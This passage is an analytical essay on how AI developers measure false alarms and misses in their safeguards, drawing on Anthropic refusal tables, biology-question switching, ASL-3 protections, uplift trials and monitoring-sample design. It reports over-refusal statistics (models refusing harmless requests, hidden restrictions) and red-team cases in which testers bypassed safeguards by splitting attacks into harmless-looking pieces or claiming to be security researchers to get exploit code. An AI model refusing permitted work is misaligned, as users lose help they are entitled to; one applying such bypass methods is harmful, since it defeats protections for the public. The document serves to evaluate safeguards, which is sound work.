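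Developers publish their own figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests and harmless but sensitive ones, in 16 subject areas and seven languages. Anthropic tested each model alone and then with the standing instructions it adds on Claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful requests it helped with, alone | The same, on Claude.ai | Harmless requests it refused, alone | The same, on Claude.ai |
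|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For all four models, the instructions reduced misses and increased false alarms, as lowering the warning threshold would. On Claude.ai, Sonnet 5 did worse than Fable 5.1 on both misses and false alarms, which a difference in threshold alone would not explain. Fable 5.1 was also better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

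Even such low rates can produce many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 1,000 sensitive requests is harmful. Out of a million sensitive requests to Fable 5.1, the instructions would turn about 49 misses into hits and add about 3,400 false alarms, or 70 for each extra hit. More than three-quarters of all refusals would then be mistakes, although the model refused only 0.34 per cent of harmless requests.

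The table also leaves out an important source of false alarms, because Anthropic ran these tests without its *classifiers*, the separate AI systems that screen conversations and can block an answer. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic said that the new safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. This suggests that users ran into blocks much more often than the table's 0.59 per cent would imply, although it isn't a false alarm rate, because some of those sessions were presumably harmful and a session can contain many requests.

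### Why companies count these errors

When an AI system refuses a harmless question, the customer usually notices at once, knows the question was harmless, and can switch to a competitor. Few people affected by a secret intelligence warning are in that position. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to review mistaken refusals, but intelligence agencies have no such reason to review their false alarms.

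At launch, for example, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user that it had done so. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that reduced these switches by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Users would have far less trouble with everyday questions, such as how to interpret a laboratory result. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company kept its restrictions on work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, including virology and toxicology.

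A false alarm also does less damage when the system passes the question to a weaker model instead of refusing it. Under the threshold formula, this justifies blocking at a lower probability of harm.

Fable 5 originally had restrictions on helping people develop advanced AI models, and it did not tell users when these applied, so customers could not complain about errors they couldn't see. Anthropic estimated that the restrictions would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company then decided to make them visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff".

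Commercial pressure biases the choice of cases towards errors that annoy paying customers, and a company that wants fewer complaints may loosen a safeguard too far. Still, Anthropic reports over-refusal alongside harmful answers for each new model, whereas Shryock's programme wrote one full post-mortem on a false alarm in two years.

### The ASL-3 protections

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 or ASL-3, against people who might use it to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Classifiers screened conversations for help with these weapons, and more than 100 security controls protected the model from theft. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed these protections. It released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, under the older ASL-2 standard.

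Anthropic's rules required the stricter protections unless the company could establish that a model was far enough below a danger threshold, so doubt alone was enough to trigger them. Anthropic also wanted practice, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had begun work on the protections in anticipation of later models. Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

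Whether this was a false alarm depends on what the warning was about. If it was about an attack, the fact that none happened doesn't show the warning was false, because the protections may have prevented one. If it was about what the model could help someone do, researchers can test the model, much as inspectors could look for Iraq's weapons.

The best such test was a randomised trial that began a month after the release. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks,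 compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

The result counts against a large benefit for beginners, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. The researchers calculated that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating the trial as a worst case. A trained biologist with a year to spend might gain more than these participants, most of whom were undergraduates.

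Results were very different for work at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four task sets where the two were compared. Language models evidently help much more with answering biology questions than with bench work, and making a weapon requires both.

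Neither study tested Opus 4 by itself, and no published assessment seems to have settled whether the model needed the protections. Anthropic (2026) discussed this difficulty when it revised its safety policy in February. According to a summary by Blockchain News, models were passing most quick tests, which made it hard to argue that the risk was low but could not prove that it was high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models arrive before the trials finish. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial received Opus 4's successor four days before the end.

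By September 2026 Anthropic judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That supports the decision to build the protections early, but it doesn't show that Opus 4 needed them. Like the American estimate that India might test a nuclear device, the 2025 precaution looks like a false alarm over a short period and more like a correct warning over a longer one.

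### Eighteen days of export controls

On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the American government imposed export controls on it and on Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone.

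Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company tested the alarm by giving the same tasks to weaker models that were already available. Several of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. On this evidence, the technique gave users nothing they could not easily get elsewhere. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

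This account comes from a company with an obvious interest in the answer, and the government did not lift the controls only because the alarm looked false. By then Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, as Poireault (2026) also reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The comparison with weaker models covers only what the Amazon researchers found, not what else someone might have done with the same technique.

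One criticism of the order that doesn't depend on hindsight is that officials could have asked for the comparison before they acted, or within a day or two, because the weaker models were available on 12 June. Anthropic has since proposed that the industry score each jailbreak partly on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools allow, which would make this comparison routine.

In response to the alarm, Anthropic blocked the reported behaviour with a new classifier, even though it had concluded that the behaviour was routine defensive work. Anthropic admits that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

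### Models too dangerous to release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write realistic paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and other harmful text. It released a small version first and then larger ones over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report, explains that the gaps between releases allowed time to study risks and benefits. By August OpenAI had released a version about half the size of the full one, and it said that misuse of this version might change its plans for releasing the rest.

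OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although outside researchers had shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. In a survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the half-size version. The small difference suggests that withholding the largest model was preventing very little by then.

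Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review at the time that he applauded the gradual release of GPT-2 but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the field would need examples of how to handle risky research and that somebody had to create them. That would be a reason for caution even if GPT-2 was harmless.

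People who have used a recent model will likely find GPT-2 feeble and may wonder why OpenAI worried, which is a good reason to suspect hindsight bias. OpenAI's evidence about misuse was also weaker than it may look. In the nine months before the full release, it came from smaller versions of the model. The company acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and careful propagandists would not disclose which software they used. The warning about GPT-2 was probably a false alarm for the months that followed, but the search for misuse can't establish that nobody misused the model.

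In April 2026 Anthropic restricted an early version of Claude Mythos to selected organisations that defend computer systems, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. About 150 organisations received it, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). Two months later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Barlow (2026), in *‘Releasing a model this capable comes with risks’*, contrasts the public launch with the months in which Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous to release.

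The quick release doesn't mean the warning was false. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer these abilities widely once it had good enough safeguards, and Fable 5 passed cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. The version without those safeguards stayed restricted.

The claim about the model's abilities is also easier to check than OpenAI's fears about fake news. In one test, Anthropic gave models known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and asked for working exploits. Mythos 5 produced them in 221 of 250 attempts. The test left out some of the browser's defences, so it overstates what the model could do to an ordinary user, but the model could clearly write exploits. Nobody knows how many criminals would have used this ability or how much damage they would have done.

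### What repeated runs can settle

Once a company has a blocked request on file, it can answer some questions about it with little effort. Staff can run the request again with the safeguard off, in a secure setting, and read the answer the user would have received. They should do this many times, because a model's answers vary. They can then give weaker models the same request, as Anthropic did in June, to see whether the answer would have added anything to what those models provide.

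AI developers can also test a new safeguard on old conversations. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity sessions from two earlier models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and compared how many of these each set of safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. An intelligence agency can also test a new indicator list on old files, but it has far fewer files than an AI developer has conversations.

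Transcripts help with reported misses as well. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, reported 11 possible breaks after about 74 hours. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that one of the 11 was permitted work on fixing a flaw. In the other 10, the testers had divided the attack into harmless-looking pieces. Four of the 10 led to a working exploit, each with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well alone, and it could test this in the same way.

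A transcript doesn't show what the user wanted. A company's own security staff and a thief may ask for the same vulnerability, and rerunning the request can't distinguish them. The transcript also can't show what a malicious user would have done with an answer he never received, or how many people never asked because they expected a refusal. A successful safeguard can therefore look like a self-negating warning. Trials such as Hong and colleagues', which use volunteers as stand-ins, can estimate what people *could* do with a model's help, but not what malicious people *would* have done.

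### Sampling alerts, non-alerts and incidents

A company could use three groups of records to assess how well a safeguard works. In an invented example, the company handles a million sessions a month, the safeguard blocks 50,000 of them, and 30 incidents of misuse later come to light among the rest.

Reviewers first read a random sample of 400 of the blocked sessions and judge eight harmful. That suggests about 2 per cent of all blocks were hits. Allowing for chance, the true share is probably between 1 and 4 per cent, so the safeguard caught between 500 and 2,000 harmful sessions and raised at least 48,000 false alarms. The sample would also show which subjects cause most of the false alarms.

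The reviewers then read 400 of the 950,000 sessions that the safeguard allowed and find nothing harmful. A sample of that size could contain no harmful sessions even if the safeguard had missed 7,000 in the whole group. It would then be catching only about one harmful session in eight. To be fairly confident that there were fewer than 100 misses, the reviewers would have to read about 28,500 allowed sessions without finding a harmful one. The 30 known incidents show that there were some misses.

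Reviewers can improve on this by sampling unevenly. In Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguard, a quick check screens all traffic and a slower classifier then evaluates whatever looks suspicious. Sessions that the quick check flags but the classifier allows are the most likely to contain misses, so reviewers should read many more of those. They still need to read some of the others, in case the quick check overlooks some kinds of misuse. Language models could do most of the reading, if people also check a random selection of the sessions that the models clear.

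Finally, reviewers should study all 30 incidents in detail.

| Records | What they would show | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Random blocked sessions | The share of blocks that are false alarms, and which subjects cause them | What blocked users would have done with an answer |
| Allowed sessions, with extra suspicious ones | Misses that nobody reported, and how common an incident's features are in ordinary use | Very rare misses, and harm that isn't visible in a transcript |
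| All known incidents | How harmful use got past the safeguard | Incidents that nobody discovered |

If 24 of the 30 incidents began with a user claiming to be a security researcher, reviewers could check how many of the allowed sessions began the same way before recommending that the safeguard block such claims.

Whoever grades a session should not know whether the safeguard blocked it or whether harm followed. The company also has to sample sessions promptly. Anthropic keeps business customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find false positives, and then deletes almost all of them. If an incident were discovered three months later, hardly any ordinary sessions from the same period would remain for comparison.

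When little is at stake, a company could go further and let through a small random share of the requests it would normally block, then see what happened. It could not responsibly do this with requests about biological weapons, where knowing the outcome would matter most.

### When a miss could be catastrophic

The case against giving false alarms equal attention is strong. In the example, the safeguard raises about 49 false alarms for each hit. If a harmful session might contribute to a pandemic, and a false alarm only means that the user gets a weaker model's answer, then 49 false alarms per hit is acceptable, and so is 4,900. Measuring the number more exactly would not change the decision to keep the safeguard, whereas an extra hour spent looking for a miss might prevent a disaster.

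Attackers also look for misses. Someone who finds a reliable way round a safeguard can use it thousands of times and share it with others, whereas a false alarm about one student's homework stays a small problem. Customers report many false alarms for free, while companies have to pay people to look for misses.

This argument is right about priorities, but it applies to fewer safeguards than its supporters may think. A wrong answer about eating disorders or illegal drugs can seriously harm a person without threatening thousands, so false alarms in those areas deserve more weight. Some false alarms also make a catastrophe more likely. If a safeguard stops a hospital's engineers from finding a flaw in their own network, an attacker using another model may find it first.

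A huge potential loss also doesn't justify a safeguard that can't tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. Such a safeguard would be as useless as sign Y in the worked example. Anthropic's 85 per cent cut in biology switches suggests that many of the earlier ones protected nobody, provided that the update didn't let more dangerous requests through. Confirming this would require a review of both false alarms and missed dangerous requests.

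Such a review need not divide its effort equally between false alarms and misses. In the example, 400 transcripts were enough for a useful estimate of false alarms because false alarms are common. Ruling out even 100 misses would take about 70 times as many transcripts.
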